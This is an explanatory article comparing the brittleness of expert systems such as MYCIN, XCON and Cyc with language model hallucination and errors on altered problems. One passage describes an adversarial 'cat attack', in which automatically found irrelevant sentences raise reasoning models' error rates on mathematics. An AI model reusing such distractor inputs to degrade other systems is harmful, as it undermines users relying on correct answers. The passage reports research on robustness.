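# Language model hallucination and brittleness compared with the brittleness of expert systems

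## Expert systems, language models and what brittleness means

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to problems in one domain, such as blood infections or the configuration of minicomputers. These programs were central to artificial intelligence research and business in the 1980s. A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers in the 1980s called expert systems brittle because they did well inside their domain but failed just outside it, without warning. Skeptics now apply the same word to language models, which invent facts, fail on slightly altered problems and make mistakes when a prompt contains an absurd distraction. People who expect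 models to keep improving reply that these errors are shrinking and have different causes. Much of the disagreement stems from how the two kinds of system are built.

### Rules and the engine that applies them

Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule for identifying an organism grown from a patient's sample. If the organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it lives without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is bacteroides.

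Suppose a doctor types in those three findings. All three conditions match, so the program stores a new fact about this patient: bacteroides, 0.6. That fact can satisfy the condition of another rule. Shortliffe gives one in *Details of the Consultation System*. If the organism is bacteroides, the doctor should choose from five drugs, including clindamycin with a weight of 0.99 and tetracycline with 0.28.

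The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that represents the strength of the evidence. It is based informally on probability theory but is not a probability. When a rule has several conditions, the program uses the certainty of the least certain one for the whole set and weakens the conclusion accordingly. A certainty factor therefore measures the strength of the evidence for a conclusion that the rules allow, but not whether the rules cover the patient's problem.

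MYCIN mostly uses a procedure called backward chaining. It starts with a goal, such as identifying the organism, and retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal. If a rule has a condition that is not yet settled, that condition becomes a new goal, and the program retrieves the rules that bear on it. The program prints a question for the doctor only when the rules cannot supply a fact. If the doctor has no answer, it ignores the rule that needs the fact and continues. The original system of the mid-1970s had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500.

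The program stores all of these rules in its knowledge base, and a separate part, the inference engine, applies them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* treats these as the two main parts of any such system. In 1974, Van Melle began to test whether they really were separate. He replaced the medical knowledge with fifteen rules about a car's horn circuit from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. The exchange worked, according to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, though it exposed a few places where the programmers had written "organism" into the code when they meant "cause". An engine of this kind can run on any knowledge that somebody can put into rules. The rules therefore determine the system's scope, meaning the range of problems its builders prepared it for, and somebody has to write more rules to widen it.

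### Training in place of rules

Developers train a language model on text instead of specifying its knowledge by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, they run a huge body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numerical weights on its internal connections, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that come next. The text has no labels that mark statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. The network has to approximate the overall pattern of language from fluent samples.

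In the next stage, post-training, developers use human ratings, worked examples or tasks that a computer can check automatically to shape how the model answers. They can also encourage abstention at this stage, which means that the model declines to answer or responds with "I don't know".

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert systems boom with the present one and regards a large model as another method of capturing knowledge, learned from the internet's text rather than coded by hand. This knowledge is extensive but uncurated, and people can hardly inspect it because it is spread over so many weights. By contrast, a doctor who wondered about one of MYCIN's questions could type WHY and read the rule behind it. A language model also has nothing quite like the knowledge base that van Melle removed from MYCIN, since the same weights hold the facts and the means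 of using them.

For years developers improved these models chiefly by scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computation rather than a new kind of method. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. The report that this article summarises, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), finds that improvements now come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they produce an answer. The main example is reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so that a hard question gets more computation than an easy one.

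"Scaling will fix it" can mean that a larger network trained on more text will stop making a certain error, or that the whole programme of improvement, including post-training and reasoning, will eliminate it. Evidence against the narrower claim does not refute the broader one.

### The two marks of brittleness

The computer scientist John McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, and by 1984 he could point to a generation of successful programs that lacked it. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that this lack made expert systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the range of problems their designers had in mind and that they "usually don't recognize their own limitations".

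Nearly four decades later, Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, described brittleness as the failure to produce reasonable outcomes, or in many cases any outcome, on "challenges just beyond the boundaries of the expertise". This is close to McCarthy's point about extension, but McCarthy emphasised the work people must do to extend a system, while Brachman and Levesque emphasise how the system behaves when it meets a case outside its scope before anyone has extended it. Together, the two accounts describe failure at or just beyond the edge of a system's scope, usually without the system recognising it. Recognition here need not involve anything mental, and a system that prints a warning meets the requirement.

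The two marks often occur together, but a system can have one without the other, as MYCIN's own family of programs shows. MYCIN's engine, without its medical rules, became a kit for building other expert systems. The kit's manual included a toy adviser on business problems, whose single rule recommended a large computer as one of the tools for a payroll problem at a company with more than 1,000 employees. In a sample run, the user entered Stanford, 10,000 employees and a problem with inventory. No rule applied, and the program printed that it was unable to make any conclusion. The system was extremely narrow, yet it reported the gap. Similarly, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when a user entered bacteria that were missing from its list.

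An expert system gives a wrong answer without warning when its rules match a case but don't cover the factor that decides it. MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else for a cholera patient who would probably die long before finishing the course.

Language models show the same separation between how much a system can answer and how well it recognizes its limits. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The second model has a wider scope, but the limits of that scope are harder for it to identify. OpenAI also reports results on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. Its model o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent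 correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. By this measure, the two models had nearly equal factual knowledge, but the newer one was far better at abstaining when it lacked the answer.

The definition is harder to apply to a language model. MYCIN's builders could print out its rules and so, with some effort, say what it covered, but a language model has no such list. Its training text touches almost every subject, and its scope may include one fact about a person, or one version of a sum, but not another. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* relays the international report's finding that general-purpose systems excel in complex contexts but fail at simple tasks such as counting objects, which is consistent with this. Testers have to find the limits of a model's scope by trial, and it is often debatable whether a given error lies outside them or is an ordinary slip well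 inside them.

### Three failures of language models

Skeptics base their case on three kinds of error. The most familiar is hallucination, which some writers prefer to call confabulation. A language model hallucinates when it presents a plausible but false statement as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The term also covers answers that contradict the user's prompt. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials, although the word has one.

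The paper traces such errors to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing. The birthday answers fit McCarthy's second mark of brittleness because the system confidently gave three dates despite an explicit invitation to abstain. Not knowing one computer scientist's birthday would not in itself make a system brittle.

Errors on slightly altered problems are harder to notice, because they only show when someone compares two versions. In a school exercise, for example, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20, and the pupil has to work out how many are left. The method stays the same if the baker becomes a florist, the numbers change, or the problem adds that five of the rolls came out darker than the rest, so a pupil who understood the first version should manage the others. If a model solves the original but subtracts the five dark rolls in the altered version,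 it may have learned a cue that usually works, such as that every number in a word problem belongs in the calculation. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The cue gives right answers in training but is not the reason they are right. A perturbation test looks for this by slightly altering many known problems and measuring how far accuracy falls. A large fall would mean that the model's scope is narrower than its score on the original problems suggests, which concerns McCarthy's first mark.

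An adversarial input is one chosen to make a system fail. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) describes an automated search for short, irrelevant sentences that lead models to wrong answers in mathematics. The search ran on a cheaper model, but the sentences it found also worked on stronger reasoning models. Adding a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, though the error rate without these additions was low. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reports that three such additions raised the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model of early 2025, from 1.5 to 4.5 percent.

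The cat sentence is also a small alteration, but it was chosen differently. A perturbation test makes changes without regard to the result, so it estimates how a model does on ordinary variants, whereas an attacker keeps whichever changes cause errors. A weakness that barely changes a model's average score can still be serious if someone can find it with little effort and reuse it on other models.

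### What the comparison means for forecasts

The comparison with the expert systems of the 1980s bears on whether current techniques will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. It isn't needed just to use today's models with care. Senator does not rule out that scaling current techniques will produce AGI, but he thinks large models are far more likely to become one more tool among many. He notes that estimates put investment in expert systems at around $1 billion for 1985 alone. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024.

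The skeptical argument is that expert systems improved as their builders added rules, but each addition extended the range of cases a system could handle without removing the limit, and took more labour to write and maintain. If language models fail for a related reason, more data and computation will also extend their range without removing its limit, as more rules did for MYCIN's successors, and a forecaster who extrapolates current trends to general AI will be repeating an old mistake. The argument depends on the two kinds of failure having related causes. Senator's parallel concerns how booms end, and he deliberately leaves aside whether hallucination will be solved. Brachman and Levesque do make the technical claim that brittleness applies equally well to systems trained on large amounts of data, but they made it in 2021, about much weaker models than those now in use.

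McCarthy's two signs of brittleness also have different implications for forecasts of general AI. If language models prove hard to extend, general AI is less likely to arrive by present methods. If their scope keeps widening but they still fail to recognize their own limits, general AI might arrive roughly on schedule and still need close supervision. McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the doctor using it had some and understood what the program could not do.

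## How expert systems failed, and how far brittleness ended them

The best-known expert systems, including MYCIN, performed their tasks well, although they also failed in strange ways. A common account of the 1980s nevertheless attributes the end of expert systems to brittleness.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN prescribed drugs for each patient from a written summary that did not identify the organism. Five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student did the same, with any textbooks they liked and no time limit. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth prescription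 for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer program had written any of them.

These evaluators accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 percent, the best of them scored 62.5, and the student scored 30. MYCIN's prescriptions and those of the hospital's own doctors covered every treatable organism in the ten cases, while two of the specialists missed one each. But in six cases the hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

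MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which supports the claim that it was as good as a specialist, but not that it was better. Some of the rejections also reflect disagreement among the experts. When MYCIN prescribed penicillin for one patient, four evaluators had chosen the same drug, while the other four wanted to add a second one and marked the advice unacceptable. A more important limitation for judging brittleness is that all ten patients had meningitis, which was well within MYCIN's scope, so the test could not show how it would treat someone with a different kind of illness.

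### What MYCIN had no way to represent

In McCarthy's example of a cholera patient, MYCIN recognised the organism and followed its own rules correctly, but recommended only an antibiotic, tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the organism, but the patient would most likely die first from the severe loss of fluid that cholera causes. McCarthy assumed that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

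He explained the omission through MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for and therefore the only things it can have information about. That set contains bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not death, illness, doctors or hospitals. A MYCIN rule can therefore connect a bacterium with a drug, but it cannot state that the patient will die before the drug takes effect.

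In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same 1984 lecture, McCarthy adds that MYCIN makes no prognosis. Its rules go straight from the facts about a patient to a treatment. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about what each treatment would do, but only their conclusions went into the program. MYCIN therefore cannot say what will happen if a patient gets penicillin.

The builders could have patched the cholera case with a rule that added fluids to the treatment whenever the organism was cholera. That rule would have stored another conclusion without the reasoning behind it, and the next disease that kills faster than its cure works would have needed its own rule. A general repair was much harder because the program would have had to represent two simultaneous processes, the antibiotic killing bacteria and the damaged intestines losing fluid. McCarthy said that finding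 a convenient way to express what people know about such concurrent events was a major unsolved problem of AI.

A new bacterium led to a different kind of failure. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN team's own account, the program chose among 120 named organisms and needed the properties of each, including its sensitivity to each drug. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease and its bacterium only after the team had finished MYCIN, so a user who entered the new name got the reply "unrecognized response". This was safer than the cholera advice, but the program could not take the case any further. MYCIN never inferred general statements, as McCarthy notes in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the closing part of the lecture, so it could not generalise from the bacteria it had on file. It also could not start a record of how patients with the new infection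 fared, because none of its variables stood for patients. MYCIN asked many questions about one patient but never compared two, and McCarthy thought this would make it difficult to modify the program to learn from its experience.

McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, came from a male patient, and the program accepted this. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes the point and reports that people without medical training found similar bugs through ignorance. The team argued in defence that a consultation assumes a cooperative and knowledgeable user. An audience member asked McCarthy whether MYCIN needed common sense, since the physician was supposed to supply it. He replied that the answer was not clear for MYCIN, but that many other kinds of program would be useless without it.

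### A rusty car with measles

In *Common Sense Reasoning*, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) retell how a program for diagnosing skin diseases concluded that a 1969 Chevrolet had measles. When the program asked whether there were spots on the body, the user said yes. The user described the spots as reddish-brown and said that there were no more of them on the trunk than elsewhere.

This example is weak evidence of practical danger, because Panton and colleagues do not name the program and real users would not ask for a skin diagnosis of a car. Their other example is more worrying because it involves an ordinary customer. A system approved a car loan for an applicant whose form gave an age of 18 and twenty years in the same job. The applicant had probably made a mistake, perhaps writing years instead of months. The system had a rule that treated long employment as a sign of good credit,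 but it had nothing that compared the length of a job with the applicant's age.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explain why such contradictions go unnoticed. Their example is a rule that any medical system might contain: if the doctor asks the patient "do you have X?" and the answer is yes, conclude that the patient has X. People find the rule sensible because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program treats these words only as labels, so the rule would work the same way if it read "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, conclude F002(B,C)". Likewise, "body" and "trunk" in the skin program were labels that a user could apply to a car as easily as to a person, and no rule connected them with the fact that cars do not catch diseases.

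### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, had a problem that suited an expert system much better. Its customers could choose the parts for a VAX-11/780 minicomputer from about 420 components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors checked each order and wrote assembly instructions. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs.

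John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON. According to McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, a prototype with about 250 rules could configure simple orders by April 1979. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had about 750 rules, because the special situations took twice as many as the basic task. The program kept growing after DEC took over. Polit (1984), in *R1 And Beyond*, describes that period from inside the company, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report XCON's size after seven years.

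| Date | Rules | State of the program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Version that DEC tested and began to use in January 1980 | McDermott; Polit |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of its language | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions and corrections | McDermott |
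| About 1984 | 2,500 | DEC's own staff maintain it | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half of the rules change each year | Soloway and colleagues |

XCON's first year in the factory also shows how a good test result can mislead. In late 1979, six experts checked its work on the 50 most recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The experts were extremely impressed, and people at DEC expected the program to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long. From May to December 1980, however, the factories filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Some of these reports came from typing errors or confusion by the person filing them. McDermott divided the causes into five roughly equal classes, two of which were wrong rules and missing rules, so the rules were at fault in about one order in six. He concluded that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the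 possible orders and was still "a very inexperienced configurer". Supervisors in the factories had to catch the errors because the program did not flag them.

Adding a rule to XCON was easy at first because of how the program chooses which rule to fire. On each cycle it compares every rule with the current state of the configuration and fires one that matches, which changes the state and therefore which rules match next. If one matching rule uses all the facts that another uses and some more, the program picks the more specific one. A maintainer can therefore correct a mistake by writing a narrow rule that takes precedence over a broad one in just that situation, without changing the broad rule. McDermott reports that in 1980 his team added two large, unplanned functions, one for incomplete orders and one for customers with special requirements, and hardly had to alter the existing rules.

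These additions also make later changes harder. After a few years, what XCON does with a particular cabinet or cable may depend on a broad rule and several exceptions, written by different people at different times. Anyone who edits the broad rule has to find the exceptions that depend on it, and anyone who removes an exception has to know why it was added. Within the first year, McDermott found duplicated rules, groups of special rules where one general rule would do, and simple tasks that the program did in needlessly complicated ways. He and three colleagues spent four person-months rewriting XCON and cut a third of its rules. About half of that reduction came from removing duplication, finding generalisations and simplifying the strategy. McDermott thought that such clutter came with building a program piece by piece, and that XCON would need rewriting again.

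By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new language it had designed for easier maintenance. If half of 6,200 rules changed each year, DEC's staff were revising about 60 a week. Getting the rules right the first time would not have prevented most of this work, because the products kept changing. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge in the system changed every year. He regards the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid as the most serious drawback that appeared once XCON was in use.

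The work also needed people with unusual skills. DEC planned a group of 12 for XCON in 1980, and most of its members had no background in AI. They needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the program alone. DEC eventually set up a training programme for maintainers, with fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

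### Cyc and the attempt to enter common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat believed that a very large store of everyday knowledge would remedy both the brittleness of expert systems and the labour of writing their rules. In 1984, at a research company in Austin, Texas, he began a project called Cyc to build one that other programs could draw on. When an expert system's specialised rules didn't cover a case, it would fall back on more general facts, much as a person does.

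Lenat and colleagues show how this would work with the rule about the doctor's question. The expert who enters the rule must first explain its terms by linking them to concepts already in Cyc. The expert says that asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc already classifies querying as a kind of communication, which in turn involves remembering. It also contains the conditions for these to succeed: the listener must understand the speaker, the speaker must want to convey the message, and the memory must be accurate. Cyc then negates each condition and proposes the results as exceptions to the rule. The patient has the symptom unless the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to give the true answer or misremembered, or unless the doctor misunderstood the reply. A conventional system would acquire such exceptions one at a time, usually after a wrong diagnosis.

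Other ways to attack the problem looked worse in the 1980s. One was to have a program reason from first principles about how a body or a machine works, rather than apply ready-made rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged that such systems were usually too slow for large real-world problems and served only for research. Another was to have a program learn from text. The Cyc team rejected this as a starting point because a program needs common sense to understand text, and because nobody writes down the most basic facts. Panton and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that President Lincoln was assassinated. Its writer assumes readers know that he was not still president two months later. No textbook or almanac was likely to say that people who die stay dead, so people would have to type such knowledge in.

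Lenat and colleagues planned to work through a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and to enter both what each article said and what its writer took for granted. At one paragraph per person per day, they estimated that this would take 150 person-years over roughly a decade. Panton and colleagues later recalled a larger plan, in which entering the knowledge was one of several ten-year efforts of 200 to 1,000 person-years each. In their 1985 paper, Lenat and colleagues were unusually open about what would count as failure. The average article then required dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected this to fall to about one new entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles, because they assumed that common sense is large but finite. If the number did not fall, they would have to look for new ways of organising the knowledge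 to keep its size manageable.

In 2006, 22 years after work on Cyc began, its developers Panton and colleagues wrote that software tools would remain idiot savants at best until common-sense knowledge "is fully represented and integrated". Cyc could by then do some of what Lenat had wanted. For instance, it could prove that the Earth cannot run a marathon, because inanimate objects cannot run marathons. A similar fact about inanimate objects and diseases would have prevented the diagnosis of the Chevrolet.

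But with millions of statements, Cyc could not be kept free of contradictions. Vampires, for example, have sharp teeth in fiction but do not exist outside it. The team therefore divided Cyc's knowledge into separate contexts and required consistency only within each one. They also had to allow exceptions to nearly every general statement. Most importantly, they still held that people must write the underlying knowledge by hand, a need that Cyc had not removed after twice the planned time. More hand-written knowledge might still have cured brittleness, but it would have taken much more time and labour than Cyc's designers had estimated.

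### Did brittleness sink expert systems?

MYCIN never entered routine use, and its builders mostly blamed things other than brittleness. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their account, cites "mundane reasons" that had nothing to do with the quality of MYCIN's decisions. Most physicians were satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take from half an hour to an hour. Upkeep was also a problem, because new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's advice out of date within five years of the end of active work on it in 1978.

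Brittleness was one of several reasons given for the failure of expert systems. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists gaps in MYCIN's knowledge, its awkward interface, and the price of computers that could run it. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted would have been content to sell MYCIN to doctors if somebody kept its knowledge current, while others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it had no way to detect its own limitations.

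The MYCIN team had an obvious interest in blaming keyboards and slow machines rather than its method, but its next program, ONCOCIN, gives that explanation some support. ONCOCIN advised doctors on chemotherapy. Its designers deliberately avoided the hard theoretical problems and fitted it around a form that doctors already had to fill in, which cut a session to five to seven minutes. It went into limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic in May 1981. ONCOCIN had no common sense, but it got into the clinic because it suited the doctors' working day. Its brittleness was also less dangerous because written treatment plans already defined most of what it needed to cover, and the doctor could change any recommendation.

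XCON fits the phrase even less well. DEC kept it even though it made mistakes on unfamiliar orders. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of university lecture notes, credits it with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent and estimated savings of $25 million a year. The expense of changing it troubled DEC. Whether this counts as brittleness depends on the definition. McCarthy's includes difficulty in extending a program beyond its original scope, which XCON's maintainers certainly had. But they also had to rewrite rules for the kind of job XCON already did because DEC kept changing its products, and they would have had to do this even if XCON had never given an absurd answer.

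Few expert systems went into operation as XCON did. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe their program as one of very few rule-based systems that ever had. If they were right, most projects of the boom ended before maintenance could become a burden. Some of them may have failed because they were brittle, but a prototype can also stall because it costs too much to finish or because nobody wants to use it, as happened with MYCIN.

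Expert systems were brittle and needed upkeep by hand because they could not learn. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. The MYCIN team tried to let medical experts enter rules without a programmer's help and largely failed. It lacked the resources to try to make the program derive rules from cases. At DEC, when a problem report exposed a wrong or missing rule, a person had to correct or write it. McCarthy described the methods of the time for changing programs as "education by brain surgery". If XCON had been able to learn from its corrected orders, it would have widened its own scope and kept up with new products.

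Cheaper hardware is a poor explanation for the decline of expert systems. In the later 1980s, general-purpose workstations undercut the specialised computers that companies had bought to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, and the firms that made those computers suffered. But cheaper hardware mostly helped the people who built expert systems. The MYCIN team had given up on a hospital version partly because the program needed a large research machine, and by the time the team wrote its final chapter, smaller and cheaper computers could run Lisp. XCON was already moving off Lisp in 1980. An average order took about 15 minutes of processor time on a VAX, and tests suggested that rewriting its rule interpreter in BLISS, a conventional programming language, would cut this to a minute and a half.

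As rule-based programs began to run on ordinary computers and use ordinary programming languages, they became harder to distinguish from other software. PUFF, a descendant of MYCIN for testing lung function, took its data directly from medical instruments instead of questioning a doctor. Wyatt, in a commentary on MYCIN's legacy, credits the project with helping to create a thriving commercial sector and considers rule-based systems still influential despite their drawbacks. In 2006, Panton and colleagues could still cite expert systems that helped to design camera lenses and place cargo, which are narrow jobs with people nearby to notice a strange answer.

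It is therefore too strong to say that brittleness sank expert systems. Brittleness limited them to jobs of that kind, and it defeated the hope that adding rules would turn them into a general intelligence. At companies that used them on a large scale, revising the rules by hand was a heavier burden than brittleness.

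## The skeptics' case: the old failure in a new kind of system

Skeptics who compare language models to expert systems make three claims, often within a page of each other. They argue that the two kinds of system fail in the same way, that they fail for the same reason, and that researchers in both periods wrongly convinced themselves that all they had left to do was scale up. A critic can hold any one of these claims without the others, and evidence that settles one may not bear on the others.

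### The same symptom

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote that deep learning can show brittleness "like all AI systems of the past". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, including language models. Mitchell defines brittleness as unpredictable errors in situations that differ from the training data. She attributes it to shortcut learning, which she thinks also explains some impressive test scores. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on several tests with names such as "reading comprehension", but many of these tests contained statistical cues that let a program score well without the skill named in the title.

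She was writing more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM from the GPT-4 period, describes a test of ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant the remaining one. ChatGPT correctly explained that switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. The columnist then changed a word or two at a time to make six versions in which switching does not help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all six. In one, the host opens door 3 and reveals the car, and ChatGPT still advised the contestant to switch to door 2.

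Six prompts to one chatbot are not enough to estimate an error rate. But the results fit both of McCarthy's signs of brittleness, because the system failed on puzzles only slightly different from one it handled well, and it justified its bad advice fluently instead of giving a warning.

Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a more careful test by Mitchell and Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*, and both people and models get this right. Lewis and Mitchell then changed the alphabet, for instance by swapping the letters *b* and *u*. In that alphabet *qrst* should become *qrsb*, because *b* now follows *t*. People were still very good at these problems, but every GPT model they tested did worse on them than on the originals. People's success rules out the explanation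 that the altered problems were simply harder for everyone.

Mitchell's account is stronger evidence for a shared symptom in expert systems and deep learning than for a shared cause. Expert systems were brittle, she writes, because the specialists who supplied the rules relied on subconscious knowledge that never reached the program, whereas deep-learning systems are brittle because they mistakenly learn to rely on cues that happen to work. She adds that researchers did not yet fully understand why neural networks are brittle, and that they disagreed about whether more layers and more data would bring real understanding or something more fundamental was missing.

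### The same cause

Brachman and Levesque do claim a common cause. In their view, AI's greatest successes, from diagnosing infections to playing Go, have come from expertise in narrow domains, and systems are brittle beyond that expertise because they have no common sense to fall back on. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge, gained from experience, to reach ordinary practical goals. People spend much of the day in routines such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. When something unusual interrupts a routine, they use common sense to find a quick explanation or a plausible next step, and turn to slower analysis only if that fails.

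On this view, common sense is more than a stock of facts. Brachman and Levesque acknowledge that by 2019 Cyc had more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules as well as millions of pieces of knowledge, but they compare systems of this sort to calculators. A person chooses the question, selects what is relevant and runs the program. The program derives a conclusion, often an interesting one, but does nothing with it. They argue that nobody has built the machinery for deciding when a situation calls for common sense, which knowledge to bring to it, and when to give up and try something else. They want researchers to step back both from entering millions of facts and from building ever larger training sets.

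"Narrow expertise" describes a Go program better than it describes a language model, whose training text touches almost every subject. But their distinction between having knowledge and using it still applies to language models. In the school exercise about the baker, a model that subtracts the five dark rolls may well answer correctly when asked whether a dark roll is still a roll, which would show that it has the fact but failed to apply it.

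Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised deep learning for years, wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) with Lenat. They write that developers train language models to be plausible but not necessarily correct, and that the models lack dependable knowledge, reasoning and models of how the world works. In one of their examples, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it said there was no way to know.

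Their paper lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. The one closest to McCarthy's complaint is an accurate picture of the limits of the system's knowledge, so that it does not present wild guesses as readily as well-supported conclusions. Another is explanation, meaning that a user should be able to keep asking why until the answers reach basic principles, and to see where each piece of knowledge came from. MYCIN's WHY command was a modest version of this.

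Lenat and Marcus propose combining a language model with a symbolic system like Cyc, which uses rules of logic to draw conclusions from explicit statements. They admit that reasoning is far too slow in a logical language rich enough to express whatever people can say in English, which is why most symbolic systems use a simpler one. They say that Cyc has ways around this problem. Lenat had spent nearly forty years on Cyc and had an obvious stake in that claim.

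Expert systems had explicit knowledge and inference engines that applied it dependably, yet they were still brittle. Of the deficits that Lenat and Marcus find in language models, expert systems clearly shared only one, the lack of a broad base of everyday knowledge, which Lenat had diagnosed in 1985. Brachman and Levesque doubt that supplying such knowledge would be enough. Both pairs say that common sense is missing, but they disagree about what it consists of, so a system that satisfied Lenat and Marcus might still look like a calculator to Brachman and Levesque.

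### The same habit

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, compares the assumptions of the researchers behind the two kinds of system. In *Likewise! AI Presumption*, published in Communications of the ACM, Hill writes that early AI researchers took facts and reasoning to be the essence of intelligence. Databases could hold the facts and logic could do the reasoning, so the remaining work seemed to be "just a matter of scaling up". Scaling up was not enough, and researchers had to add probabilities, planning scripts and common-sense extensions to make expert systems work better. Researchers now take language to be the essence of intelligence, and computers hold plenty of text, so the remaining work again seems to be scaling up. Developers have again had to make additions, this time tuning and human feedback.

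Hill wants to expose hidden assumptions, including that writing contains intelligence. Linguists have traditionally regarded writing as secondary to speech, because people plan and edit what they write and have to learn to write deliberately. Training on recorded speech might remove that assumption, though Hill suspects another would take its place. Hill concedes that an argument from analogy is not deductive, and that past hubris does not prove that present efforts will fail.

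Other skeptics make a similar case. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus lists expert systems, two statistical methods and IBM's Watson among AI's past fads. Mitchell quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1984 that inflated expectations could end in what he called an AI winter, with failed companies and no money for research. One began about five years later. She also borrows an argument from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who objected to treating every improvement in a program as a step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

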